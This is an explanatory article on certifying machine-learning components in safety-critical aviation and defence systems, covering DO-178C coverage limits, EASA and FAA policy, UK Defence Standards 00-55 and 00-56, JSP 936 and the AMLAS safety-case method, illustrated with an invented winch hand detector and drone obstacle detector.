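In test 1, the sum for unit 1 is positive and the other two are negative, so the first decision comes out both ways. The second decision comes out one way in test 1 and the other in test 2. Together, the two tests therefore run every statement and take every branch. Because each decision has only one condition, they also satisfy the Level A coverage measure. If the program passed the score to another system instead of making the second decision itself, test 1 would be enough.

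But in the untested case, something very warm is almost touching the drum, and the drum keeps turning. Neither test could have caught this, because units 2 and 3 were at zero in both. The developer could replace the −3 in the last formula with any other number and the network would still pass both tests. The network applies one of six formulas to the readings, depending on which units are above zero, and the tests covered two of them.

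If a programmer had written a similar exception by hand, such as "if warmth plus closeness is above 1.8, let the drum turn", it would have been a separate branch. Neither test would have run that branch, and the coverage tool would have reported it as untested. In the network, the exception comes from the values of the weights, which a coverage tool does not examine.

Two tests would not satisfy DO-178C, which also requires tests of each requirement with normal and abnormal inputs. Any competent tester would try both readings at their maximum, which exposes this fault. With two inputs, a tester could try every combination in steps of 0.01, which takes about 10,000 tests. But a camera picture of only 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, and even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2 to the power of 10,000 possible pictures, a number with more than 3,000 digits.

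Large networks have the same weakness. In an experiment cited in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022), one randomly chosen input achieved 100% code coverage. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace) also notes that a single test case can be enough. Researchers have proposed measures that count active units instead of lines of code, but Dmitriev and colleagues consider many of the new methods immature.

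### What an assessor can still check

The coverage objective is therefore easy to meet, but meeting it provides almost no evidence about what the network learned. An engineer can trace the fault in the small network by hand because it has only 13 weights and constants, but nobody can do this with millions. Dmitriev and colleagues treat such tracing as practically impossible and conclude that a trained model cannot meet DO-178C's traceability objectives. For the same reason, reviewers cannot judge the accuracy or consistency of the weights by reading them.

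DO-178C has rules for configuration files, which it calls parameter data items, and they suit a short table of settings. The rules require the developer to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents, so a developer who treated a large network's weights as a configuration file would still have to verify everything the network does.

Much of the other work carries over. *Configuration management* means recording the exact version of everything that goes into a product, and developers can do this for training data and weights as well as for code. Dmitriev and colleagues find the objectives for configuration management, planning and quality assurance achievable at any level, although the data sets may be unusually large. Requirements for the whole system also still work, because a tester can check whether the drum stops in a fifth of a second without knowing how the component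 works inside.

Timing analysis can even be easier than for conventional software. The small network does nearly the same arithmetic whatever the readings, so its running time hardly varies. This advantage may disappear on a graphics processor or another chip with many cores, where programs compete for memory. Dmitriev and colleagues describe such chips as a separate certification challenge. DO-178C applies unchanged to the conventional software around the network, such as the operating system and the camera driver.

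### How a network can reach Level D

Dmitriev and colleagues found that a developer could meet all the objectives for Level D, the lowest level that has any, with a trained network. They considered only networks that are trained on examples before entering service and do not change afterwards.

Dmitriev and colleagues' approach depends on the system engineers training the network before software development begins. They hand the trained network to the software team, who write code that carries out its arithmetic. Since a programmer can write that code directly from the network, the network counts as the low-level requirements. The written requirements that guided the training, such as the fifth of a second, count as the high-level requirements. The developers can write, review and test the code against these requirements in the usual way. Dmitriev and colleagues took this division from an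 example in DO-331, a supplement to DO-178C on developing software from models.

Level D sets no objectives for low-level requirements, so nobody has to review them, trace them or show that the tests cover them. It also doesn't require measuring structural coverage of the code. The remaining objectives include testing the program against the high-level requirements with normal and abnormal inputs, and checking that it works on the target computer.

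The analysis holds, but only because Level D requires so little. The network passes because nobody has to look inside it, and a tangled conventional program could pass for the same reason. That may be acceptable when a failure would be minor. Level C raises the number of objectives from 26 to 62, including those on low-level requirements and coverage that Level D omits. Under DO-331, a developer could meet most of the objectives for verifying low-level requirements by testing on a data set, but Dmitriev and colleagues acknowledge that this does not solve the traceability and coverage problems.

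Collins Aerospace has done this with a real product, its Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests an altitude to the pilot. The function uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needed much more computing. Collins deliberately chose a Level D function, because a pilot can ignore a poor suggestion. It gave the FAA a description of the network and its operational design domain, the training data and process, and the test results. The two then agreed how this evidence would show compliance, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, its usual document for settling novel certification questions. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, stress that the network had to meet all the normal assurance requirements.

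### Do the standards deny clearance?

DO-178C does not prohibit machine learning, and the FAA recognises the standard as an acceptable means of compliance but not the only one. DO-178C also allows alternative methods. A developer using one has to describe it in the plans, show that it satisfies the objectives and persuade the certification authority. The standard suggests an assurance case, which resembles a safety case, as one way to present the reasons. A supplier can therefore argue for a learned component under DO-178C too, although the argument has to address the standard's objectives as well as the safety of the system.

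Above Level D, developers and authorities in practice have no settled alternative to tracing and coverage. Regulators have also added limits. In the March 2024 issue of its concept paper on machine learning, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, said it would at first accept only applications whose learned part contains no Level A or B items, because there was little operating experience and no available means of compliance for some of the hardest objectives. EASA would therefore reject a learned hand detector that was the only protection on a helicopter hoist, but might accept the same detector behind a steel guard. The refusal would come from EASA's policy, which it intends to revisit, not from the text of DO-178C.

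EASA's concept paper keeps assurance levels, scaling requirements to the harm a failure could cause, but adds objectives suited to learning. For instance, the developer has to keep test data separate from training data and verify that the network remains stable throughout its operational design domain. This suggests that the misfit comes mainly from the objectives DO-178C attaches to each level, and that software could still be graded by potential harm under different objectives.

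### Civil standards for learned aviation software in 2026

A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE (Europe) and SAE (United States) has worked since 2019 on a standard for aviation systems that use machine learning. In August 2025, SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first issue will cover only Levels C and D because the committee could not agree on guidance for Levels A and B.

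They also report that the FAA is concerned about the draft's emphasis on how developers build a network. The FAA wants more evidence about the finished network, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. Penny and colleagues made a similar criticism of prescribed methods in 2001.

European rules are also unfinished. EASA published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025 and a third, draft issue of its concept paper in June 2026, it told a conference of aviation regulators in September (EASA, 2026). According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and to systems that may operate with no person present. Comments on the proposed rules closed in March, but EASA had not yet published its responses in September.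 A second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation. For now, both EASA and the FAA set the requirements for learned components project by project.

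## How the present standards handle programmable elements

The Ministry of Defence already has a software standard that applies to learned components, while EASA and the FAA settle their requirements for such components project by project. Issue 5 of 00-55 sets six objectives for any programmable element that could affect safety, whether a person wrote its rules or training produced them. The objectives allow neural networks, but the civil standards the Ministry has adopted for meeting these objectives rely on assurance levels.

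### Where the objectives came from

Five of the six objectives come from the University of York. In *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, Hawkins, Habli and Kelly looked for what DO-178C, IEC 61508, ISO 26262 and good practice have in common despite their different terminology. They found four principles, plus a fifth about how much confidence the other four need, and called the set "4+1".

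| Objective in 00-55 | What the supplier must do | York principle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Define safety requirements that deal with the element's contribution to hazards | 1 |
| 2 | Keep the intent of those requirements while breaking them down into detail | 2 |
| 3 | Demonstrate that the element satisfies them | 3 |
| 4 | Find and mitigate hazardous behaviour, including in how the element generates and uses data | 4, without the words on data |
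| 5 | Establish confidence in proportion to the element's contribution to risk | "4+1" |
| 6 | Address the safety consequences of adaptive behaviour | None |

According to the University of York's *Standardisation and Practice in Safety Critical Systems Engineering*, these principles are the basis for both Defence Standards. York's John McDermid was the lead author of 00-56 and contributed to 00-55. The university wrote this for a national research assessment, which gave it good reason to exaggerate its influence, but the wording supports its claim. *Benign Software* (2014), a Ministry of Defence safety leaflet, reproduces the first two principles from Issue 5 of 00-56, and they are York's sentences with "software" changed to "PE".

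The leaflet has five principles and the 2023 guidance in 00-56 has six, so the Ministry must have added the one on adaptive behaviour after June 2014.

### The first five objectives and a hand detector

For Objective 1, engineers treat the software as a black box and ask how it could contribute to a hazard. A learned component causes no special difficulty at this stage. Hawkins and colleagues want each requirement to address a specific dangerous failure, such as a fault in some infusion pumps that made the software read one keystroke as several. A nurse who entered 10 millilitres an hour could deliver 100.

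The requirement "the hand detector shall be accurate" is too vague for the winch. The detector could miss a hand, detect it too late, or report one that isn't there and stop a lifeboat halfway down. Each failure needs its own requirement, because a network that stops the drum more readily will miss fewer hands but strand more lifeboats.

Objective 2 addresses errors that engineers can introduce when they turn a sound requirement into detail. Hawkins and colleagues cite a Lufthansa Airbus A320 that landed in heavy rain at Warsaw in September 1993. Its designers wanted to stop two braking devices, the spoilers and the thrust reversers, from deploying in the air. The software therefore released the spoilers only if each main landing gear carried more than 12 tons or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. The thrust reversers could deploy only if both gears carried that weight.

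The pilots had banked the aircraft for a crosswind that turned out to be a tailwind. The aircraft touched down on one side, and the wheel skidded over the water without spinning up. Neither condition for deployment was met, so neither device deployed, and two of the 70 people aboard died. The software had met its detailed requirements, but they did not cover every way the aircraft could be on the ground.

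Hawkins and colleagues find that the civil standards are good at linking requirements but weaker at preserving the intent behind them. Objective 2 concerns intent, which helps suppliers of learned software because they can preserve it without tracing requirements to individual weights. Where machine learning makes tracing impossible, the Ministry of Defence requires the supplier to maintain the intent some other way and document the approach in its safety management plan.

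In the hand detector, much of the intent is in the pictures and their labels. If the labellers marked only bare hands, the network could learn the labels perfectly and still ignore a gloved hand. This is the same kind of mistake as at Warsaw, but it is harder to find among 100,000 labels than in two lines of logic.

Objective 3 requires a demonstration that the element meets its requirements. Hawkins and colleagues consider it neither feasible nor prudent to prescribe the technique, because the right one depends on the technology and on how critical the software is. They do expect a combination of techniques. They cite NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which was probably lost in 1999 because its software shut down the descent engines too early. The tests had not adequately checked how the software handled brief, misleading signals from the touchdown sensors. The equivalent for the hand detector would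 be tests with spray on the lens or a frozen video frame, as well as more good pictures.

Objective 4 concerns dangerous behaviour that the requirements do not mention, which may occur even if the software meets every requirement. In 2005 a Boeing 777 out of Perth gave its pilot false indications, and its autopilot behaved dangerously. One of its accelerometers had failed about four years earlier, and the software had correctly switched to a backup. But after a restart the software no longer recognised the first accelerometer as faulty, so when the backup also failed, the software went back to using the first. The pilot had to disengage the autopilot to return safely.

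Hawkins and colleagues report that analysing software for such hazards is the part of their principles that existing standards cover least. Under the standards, system engineers analyse hazards and software engineers show that the code is correct. This leaves a gap for conventional software, and the gap is much bigger for a trained network because nobody specified most of its behaviour. The Ministry's added wording on data also matters more for a trained network, since a batch of mislabelled pictures can be as dangerous as a faulty line of code.

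Objective 5 determines how thoroughly the supplier has to do all this. The primary flight computer of the Boeing 777 is the only means of controlling the aircraft in pitch, roll and yaw, so it needed the highest level of assurance, including triple redundancy and mathematical proofs. The Sizewell B nuclear power station has a hard-wired protection system as a backup to its computerised one. Because the two fail independently, the software needs less assurance than it would alone. A winch maker can similarly add a steel guard, which may be a cheaper way to meet Objective 5 than gathering more evidence about the network.

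### Does a frozen model count as adaptive?

The sixth objective can be read as covering every learned component, because training is itself a form of adaptation. It can also be read more narrowly, as covering only behaviour that changes in service, which would exclude a network with frozen weights.

The narrow reading has more support. The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) contrasts models that stay fixed after training with adaptive systems, which adjust their behaviour using real-time feedback. In JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence lists adaptive behaviour separately from reduced traceability and unpredictable outputs, which are problems for frozen networks too. Part 1 of 00-56 mentions the difficulty of tracing machine learning in its notes on managing requirements, which fall under Objective 2. None of this is a definition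 that binds a contract under 00-55, so a supplier would be wise to include its reading in the safety management plan.

Whether a hand detector with frozen weights counts as adaptive makes little difference, because the first five objectives apply to it either way. If the network misclassifies a wet glove as a rope, that is hazardous behaviour under Objective 4.

A detector that keeps learning on deck may become less safe after it passes its tests. If it counts every operator override as a needless stop of the drum, then after a month with impatient operators it may react to fewer hands than the tested version did. The supplier would have to limit how far the network can change, check each new version before it takes control, or somehow argue that every version it could become is safe. According to the University of York, safety cases traditionally assume that engineers can assess the risks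 before a system enters use, and this assumption is clearly invalid for systems that adapt in operation. Its researchers have worked on safety cases that change along with the system.

Some designs fall between the two. A supplier might retrain the detector ashore every six months and send out new weights. Each version is frozen while in use, so this looks more like an ordinary software update, which 00-55 also covers. A network with fixed weights that retains information from earlier video frames is harder to classify, because its output for the same frame can differ depending on the frames before it.

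### From a proposed standard to an evaluation

The Ministry of Defence's munitions code of practice, *Defence Code of Practice (DCOP) 109 Software and Programmable Hardware* (2026), describes how a supplier shows that it has met the objectives. The supplier first analyses the hazards of the whole system to identify the functions that affect safety. It cannot do this for the hand detector alone, because it needs to know what the winch lifts, who stands near the winch and what else protects them. Where the supplier does not know, 00-55 requires it to document its assumptions and, where possible, validate them. If it cannot validate them before delivery, someone may have to monitor them in use.

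Next, the supplier proposes an open standard for developing the software. The Ministry has already adopted three, and the code gives them in order of preference:

1. IEC 61508, in its 2010 edition
2. DO-178B or DO-178C, together with ARP4754, a guide to developing aircraft systems
3. DO-254, for airborne electronic hardware, also with ARP4754

A supplier that chooses one of these and follows the adoption instructions in 00-55 does not need a separate evaluation of the standard, because the committee responsible for 00-55 has already evaluated it. Any other standard has to be independently evaluated against the adoption practices in Annex A. This gives suppliers a good reason to choose from the list, even for a component that none of the three standards was written for.

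The supplier then compares the open standard with the objectives of 00-55 and lists the shortfalls. These make up the *Military Delta*, the gap between the evidence that the open standard yields and what the Ministry of Defence needs. In Part 2 of 00-56, the Ministry names artificial intelligence as a potential shortfall of open standards, along with cyber security and data safety. Other shortfalls are unrelated to new technology. IEC 61508, for instance, does not explicitly require a safety case.

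The supplier fills each gap with a *derived safety requirement*, an extra requirement that arises from the analysis instead of coming directly from the customer. If the winch maker chose IEC 61508, part of its list might look like this (the requirements are invented):

| Gap | Derived safety requirement |
|---|---|
| The standard does not specify how training pictures should represent the deck | The pictures shall cover every agreed combination of glove, light and weather |
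| It does not specify how to look for misleading cues | Testers shall vary sleeves, gloves and ropes separately and record which ones change the result |
| It does not specify how to recognise a picture the network cannot judge | Conventional code shall detect a dark or frozen picture and alert the operator within half a second |

Part 2 of 00-56 suggests four ways to make up for a shortfall, and some suit a network better than others. The supplier can work to a higher integrity level, but under DO-178C this would mostly add objectives that a trained network cannot meet. It can also test to stricter coverage criteria. Code coverage reveals almost nothing about the weights, but coverage of the operating conditions would be useful. More independent review can help if the reviewers examine the data. The fourth option, making the system depend less on the component through redundancy or diversity,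 works best because it does not require anyone to understand the network.

The guidance also recommends designs that place the highest integrity requirements on simple elements and avoid relying on complex ones. On the winch, the guard should therefore provide as much of the protection as possible.

Before signing the contract, the supplier and the accountable person must also agree how much evidence the supplier will provide and how detailed it will be. According to the munitions code, this and the choice of open standard are the two requirements people most often overlook at this stage, and evidence not agreed in advance tends to be poor or missing. The Chinook Mk3 shows how expensive poor or missing evidence can be. For a learned component, JSP 936 advises the Ministry's teams to consider access to the data and algorithms as well as the finished model, and to settle who owns them.

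Two documents summarise the software work. The first is a *safety management plan for the programmable elements*, which defines the scope of the work and the dependencies on items that others supply. It also covers supporting software that affects safety, such as test systems. For the hand detector, the plan could cover the tool for labelling pictures and any pictures that the Ministry provides. The second is a *safety summary*, which identifies the programmable elements, explains their architecture and summarises the claims, arguments and evidence. It contributes to the safety case for the whole system.

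The code also calls for a report that justifies the chosen integrity level, and for access to any evidence that the other documents cite. For example, if the safety summary relies on a test with 20,000 pictures, the evaluators should be able to see those pictures.

Finally, independent specialists evaluate the software against both 00-55 and the agreed open standard, and recommend what to do about any shortfalls. A network that meets all six objectives could still fail to comply with the open standard, for example because nobody can trace its weights. Such a failure need not end the project, because Part 1 of 00-56 covers departures from an agreed process standard. The supplier uses engineering judgement to choose mitigations and agrees them with the safety committee, which includes the Ministry, the supplier and others with a stake in the system's safety.

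The supplier can also avoid a poor fit by proposing something other than an established open standard. Part 1 of 00-56 recognises that novel technologies may require emerging standards from other fields, even incomplete ones. A supplier might, for example, propose AMLAS, a University of York method for arguing that a learned component is safe.

For technologies that 00-55 does not cover at all, the Ministry of Defence requires a mitigation strategy based on "sensible application of the assurance requirements", and the safety committee has to approve that strategy. The standard is meant to be independent of technology, but according to a note in it, this is unlikely ever to be fully achievable.

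### Assurance levels inside a goal-based standard

Most suppliers will in practice still work to an assurance level, because the adopted standards include them. They have to justify the level, carry out the activities it requires and show an evaluator that they did so.

This arrangement makes sense because the Ministry has no software development standard of its own, and an open standard gives suppliers and evaluators the familiar starting point they lacked between 2005 and 2014. It also suits the conventional software around a neural network. That software affects safety too, because if the camera driver delivers pictures two seconds late, even an accurate network cannot prevent injury to the hand.

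Objective 5 also calls for matching effort to risk. Hawkins and colleagues note that many standards use assurance levels for this purpose, so levels are compatible with the York principles. Because the supplier has to list the Military Delta, reaching a level does not prove that the software is safe. This is an improvement on a scheme in which reaching the level is the only argument for safety.

The "delta" may be small for a conventional program, as the term suggests. For a trained network, however, it may contain most of the safety argument, because the civil standard covers the surrounding software and little of the behaviour that matters. 00-55 allows a supplier to fill a gap of any size, but a buyer who sees "IEC 61508 with additional requirements" on the cover could easily assume that the civil standard covers most of the safety argument.

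The shortcut for adopted standards makes this more likely. The committee's evaluation establishes that IEC 61508 can serve as a route to compliance with 00-55, but not that it suits a particular hand detector. An evaluator who accepts the adoption without checking that suitability could approve a thorough record of how engineers developed the camera software, with too little evidence about whether the camera detects gloved hands.

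The munitions code's claim that only a rigorous development process can deal with bugs has a similar effect. It uses "bugs" to mean errors in the program code, often caused by poor requirements. That description hardly fits a network that misses a glove because its training pictures contained too few gloves, since the program code running the network may be flawless. Rigour would still help if the supplier applied it to collecting and checking pictures, but the process activities in the adopted standards were designed for program code.

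The code is also inconsistent about what determines the required rigour. One paragraph ties it to the severity of the hazard if the software fails. Under another, evaluators should check that it matches the software's contribution to the hazard, which is closer to Objective 5. The difference matters for a detector behind a steel guard, because the detector contributes far less to the risk with the guard in place, but a crushed hand is just as severe. The guard may lower the required rigour to a level a network can meet if evaluators consider contribution, but it has no effect if they consider severity alone. The second reading should prevail because Objective 5 is in the standard itself and the code is guidance on complying with it.

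### What JSP 936 adds

The Ministry published JSP 936, its policy on dependable AI, in November 2024. A Joint Service Publication binds the Ministry's own staff, so its requirements usually reach suppliers through contracts. Besides safety, the policy covers matters such as ethics and human involvement, and it applies well beyond weapons and vehicles, for example to a language model that helps with personnel matters.

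It names 00-55 as the primary standard for software, but says the standard currently covers only non-AI software and machine learning. Other kinds of AI may need "additional considerations". An example might be a planner that searches thousands of possible routes using hand-written rules. Engineers can trace every line of its code to a requirement and still not be able to predict which route it will choose. The six objectives are general enough to apply to such a planner, so the limitation is probably in the detailed guidance.

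For a learned component, the policy fills in several details that the objectives leave open. Project teams must analyse the hazards that using AI introduces. The analysis should include ways the data could fail, and the team must pass any new hazards back to the system engineers. This addresses the weakness that Hawkins and colleagues found in the civil standards. Engineers should break each requirement down in the usual way if they can, and keep the traces. Otherwise, they must show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the requirement's intent.

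The requirements on data are the most specific. A project needs three separate sets: one to train the model, one for the developers to test it, and one for a different team to verify it. The data should have four properties, which for the hand detector might mean the following:

- *Relevant*: the pictures show winches on ships' decks, not hands on office desks.
- *Complete*: they cover the range of weather, light and clothing that the detector will encounter.
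- *Balanced*: rare but important cases appear often enough for the network to learn them.
- *Accurate*: the labels are right, and the pictures come from the same kind of camera as the one on the winch.

Completeness and balance can conflict. Suppose a hand comes near the drum in one video frame out of 10,000. If the training pictures keep that proportion, a network that never stops the drum is right 99.99% of the time. The supplier therefore has to include many more pictures of hands than normal work on deck would produce. But if it uses the same mixture to measure how often the network stops the drum needlessly, it may misjudge how often this will happen at sea.

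JSP 936 also recommends collecting verification data separately where possible. If a supplier films a winch for an hour and sorts the frames into three sets at random, almost identical frames will end up in all three, and the verification team will be testing the network on pictures very like those it learned from. The policy allows a project to divide a single collection if each part has the same characteristics as the whole, but checking for this would not detect the problem. Filming separately, on another ship and another day, probably would. The Ministry also calls for care with synthetic pictures, because a network may pick up on features that a person would not notice.

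Verification has to cover the whole operational design domain, including its boundaries and realistic edge cases. The team must also show that the component behaves safely when it receives inputs from outside the domain, so if the detector's domain ends at dusk, they must test what it does at night. After an update, the team must test old behaviour as well as new, since a network that learns to recognise a new type of glove may stop recognising an old one. When the Ministry buys a civil robot that contains AI, it must identify the Military Delta in the robot's domain and test for any loss of performance. This delta includes gaps in the paperwork and differences in operating conditions, such as mud, smoke or an enemy who tries to fool the camera.

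The Ministry accepts that some AI applications will be unable to meet all of these requirements. A project can tailor them if it assesses the risk of doing so and manages any additional risk. This is looser than the clause-by-clause tailoring of 00-56. It makes the policy workable for a technology that changes quickly, but the projects that most need a requirement may ask to drop it.

JSP 936 limits this flexibility. It uses the term *assurance risk* for the risk from weaknesses in the assurance process itself, such as imprecise requirements or lost traceability. In some applications this risk will be too great, and the Ministry must not adopt AI there. The policy sets no threshold and lists no forbidden uses, so the people responsible for each system have to decide. For AI components with major or higher risks, they should also record why AI is a better choice than existing technology. The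 winch maker, for example, would have to explain why the camera is better than a guard switch.

The Ministry left more detailed guidance to Part 2 of JSP 936, which was to include a framework for assessing ethical risk and advice on AI life cycles. Part 2 had not yet been published in November 2024. The Military Aviation Authority drew on the policy for its own notice in October 2025, citing Part 1 but not mentioning Part 2.

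## Building the safety argument for a learned component

Under 00-55, a supplier who cannot trace a network's weights to its requirements has to argue in some other way that the network is safe. Three British documents help with that argument. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the University of York's method. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), of the consultancy Adelard, finished a set of safety case templates in the same month. The Safety Critical Systems Club issued SCSC-153B, the third version of its assurance objectives, in January 2022. The Ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) paid for Adelard's templates, and two of its staff reviewed a draft of AMLAS.

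Suppose a small uncrewed aircraft carries spare parts around an air base in daylight. (The aircraft and its figures are invented.) A neural network processes images from a forward-facing camera and marks anything the aircraft might hit, such as a mast, crane or tree. When the network marks an obstacle on the flight path, conventional code brings the aircraft to a hover. The supplier trained the network once, on labelled images, and then froze its weights. If the network misses a crane, the aircraft may hit it and fall on someone below. If the network marks cranes that are not there, the aircraft may hover until its battery runs low and then have to land somewhere unsafe.

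### Two notations

An argument with a hundred claims is hard to follow in prose, so engineers draw it. AMLAS uses Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), in which each kind of statement has its own shape. A *goal* is a claim, a *strategy* explains how smaller goals add up to a larger one, and a *solution* is a piece of evidence. Other shapes hold the context in which a goal applies, the assumptions behind it and the justification for a choice. In words, a small GSN argument for the aircraft might read:

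- *Goal:* The detector reports obstacles on the flight path early enough for the aircraft to stop.
- *Context:* The aircraft flies in daylight, without fog, at no more than 15 metres per second.
- *Strategy:* Argue separately about the distance the aircraft needs and the distance at which the network sees obstacles.
    - *Goal:* The aircraft can stop within 30 metres of a report. *Solution:* a braking calculation and flight tests.
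    - *Goal:* The network reports obstacles at least 30 metres away. *Solution:* test results on pictures that the developers never saw.
- *Assumption:* The brakes work equally well with a full load.

Braking from 15 metres per second at 5 metres per second squared takes 22.5 metres. The camera, network and autopilot need half a second to react, which adds 7.5 metres and brings the distance to 30 metres.

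A GSN *pattern* is a reusable argument with blanks. Curly brackets mark the details the supplier must fill in, and a diamond marks a goal that still needs support.

Adelard's templates use Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE). A CAE diagram can contain the same claims and evidence, but each step also has a *side claim*, which states why the smaller claims are enough to establish the larger one. Here the side claim would be that an aircraft will not hit an obstacle if it sees it 30 metres away and can stop within 30 metres. Writing this down makes it easier to see that it is false for moving obstacles. Another drone flying towards the aircraft at the same speed closes the gap twice as fast, and a crane can swing into the path when the aircraft is 10 metres away. The supplier would have to limit the claim to fixed obstacles or deal with moving ones separately.

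An author could record the same reasoning in GSN as a justification, and using CAE does not guarantee that the author will write it down. Bloomfield and colleagues, for example, often omit side claims from their own outline diagrams, although they say a real case would need them.

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS starts from the safety requirements for the whole system. In each of its six stages, the team produces evidence and uses it to fill in a GSN pattern. Together, the completed patterns make up the safety case for the component.

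| Stage | What goes in | Claim that comes out | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component's job | The component meets the safety requirements allocated to it in the stated environment | The arguments from the other stages |
| 2. Safety requirements | The allocated requirements | The requirements on the model are a valid translation of them | Expert review, simulation |
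| 3. Data | The requirements on the model | The data are good enough for developing and verifying the model | A report justifying the data requirements, a log of how the team produced the data, validation results |
| 4. Model learning | The requirements, development data and internal test data | The team developed the model in a sufficient way | Development log, internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The finished model, the requirements and separate verification data | The model meets each requirement on inputs that its developers did not use | Test results, sometimes proofs, and a log showing independence |
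| 6. Deployment | The model and descriptions of the system, its surroundings and its hardware | The component still meets the allocated requirements once installed and in use | Integration tests, monitoring, a record of assumptions |

The team can return to an earlier stage at any point. If the detector fails verification in low sun, for example, the team may need more pictures taken in low sun, or the engineers may have to change the requirement.

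### From a hazard to a score

Nothing in the scoping stage depends on machine learning. The requirement to report a fixed obstacle at least 30 metres away would be the same for a radar. Other equipment, such as a forward-facing laser rangefinder that fails independently of the camera, can reduce what the engineers require of the network.

The GSN pattern for this stage contains an explicit assumption that the system engineers have identified the right requirements. Evidence for this assumption belongs in the safety case for the whole aircraft. If nobody thought about overhead cables, the supplier can follow AMLAS faithfully and produce a sound argument that covers only masts and cranes. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, the peer-reviewed account of AMLAS, report a similar problem with software that supports the diagnosis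 of prostate cancer. Its developers had applied AMLAS, but deployment exposed hazards they had not identified during design. In one, the software classified a cancer correctly but marked too little of the tissue. The discovery led the developers to revisit their hazard analysis.

In the second stage, engineers turn the allocated requirements into quantities they can measure on a model. They also have to turn the safety target for the whole aircraft into a number for the network, a step that *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) treats in detail. Under AMLAS, the model's requirements must cover at least performance and *robustness*, which means performing well on inputs that differ somewhat from the training data.

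In Paterson and colleagues' worked example, a self-driving car's stop-sign detector has to find a sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. At 30 frames a second, a 1% false-report rate would produce a false stop sign about every three seconds. The car therefore has to wait until the detector reports a sign in several frames before it brakes, and it keeps moving while it waits. If the aircraft's camera takes 10 frames a second and the autopilot waits for three more of them, the aircraft flies another 4.5 metres, and the 30-metre requirement becomes 34.5 metres.

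Paterson and colleagues then replace the three requirements with one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines how many objects a model finds, how many of its reports are correct and how well its boxes fit the objects. The conversion is the weakest step in their example. Two detectors can have the same score even though one misses more signs and the other reports more signs that aren't there, and a good average can hide poor results at 80 metres. They say the developer must show that the threshold satisfies all three original requirements, and they list precise measures for safety among the open questions. Hawkins and colleagues had warned against relying on a single measure in the 2021 guidance.

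For the aircraft, it would be safer to count missed obstacles and false detections separately, and to break down both counts by distance and type of obstacle. A crane fills much of the image at 30 metres, but a cable may be only a pixel wide.

### Pictures, training and tests

The data stage uses the same four properties as JSP 936: relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. Completeness soon becomes unmanageable. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a road-sign reader with 43 types of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. For the aircraft, six types of obstacle, four kinds of light, four kinds of weather and four backgrounds make only 384 combinations, or 1,152 if the team adds three levels of motion blur. Some of these will have no pictures. The team can list those gaps exactly, but has to use judgement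 to explain why they don't matter.

The stop-sign example includes several such judgements. The pictures came from Germany but the car would drive in the UK, so the developers had to remove signs that British roads don't have. They had used a different camera from the car's and argued that its performance was comparable. They had too few pictures of heavy rain, so they added synthetic ones. Each decision may be reasonable, but a reviewer who sees only "relevance: satisfied" in the diagram would not learn that the camera was different.

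Labels matter as much as pictures. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal scans in which the same model made 30% fewer errors after three specialists began settling disagreements over labels by discussion instead of majority vote. For the aircraft, labellers might disagree about whether a thin branch counts as part of a tree.

AMLAS claims only that the data requirements make it possible to develop a model that meets its safety requirements. The next two stages address whether the team has developed one.

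During model learning, the developers train many candidates, test them on internal data and choose one. They record their decisions in a log, which is the main evidence that they worked adequately. But the log mostly contains reasons, such as that a certain type of network has worked for self-driving cars, and those reasons may be bad. The internal test results are stronger evidence, but they overstate how well the chosen model performs, because if the developers test 50 candidates on the same pictures and keep the best, part of its lead will be luck.

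A separate team therefore verifies the model. Hawkins and colleagues want this team to try to make it fail, using pictures the developers have never seen. The pictures are kept from the developers because they can train a network to pass any particular test without fixing the weakness that the test exposed. So if the aircraft's detector fails and the developers see the pictures it failed on, the verifiers need new pictures for the next attempt.

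Paterson and colleagues add that verification data, unlike development data, need not be balanced or complete. The data should contain a disproportionate number of realistic but difficult cases, such as a grey mast against a grey cloud with rain on the lens. This makes them useful for finding failures but, like the balanced pictures for the winch, unsuitable for estimating how often the detector will fail in service.

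For some models, engineers can prove properties as well as test them. A common kind of proof shows that changing a given picture by less than a stated amount cannot alter the network's answer. According to Hawkins and colleagues, an engineer who knows that a network tolerates pixel changes of less than 0.06 still knows little about how it copes with rain. The DeepCert tool is closer to what an engineer needs because it models fog directly. A supplier can use it to establish how much fog the network tolerates, but only for the pictures in the verification set. Proof methods also do not yet scale to many of the networks that industry uses. Bloomfield and colleagues found that proofs about small changes to the input added limited confidence.

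### Installing the model

The deployed network may differ from the one the verifiers tested. In the stop-sign example, the developers used one software library, but the car's computer needs a lighter version that stores the weights less precisely. The team therefore has to repeat the verification on the car's hardware. This is one of the easier problems because the tests already exist.

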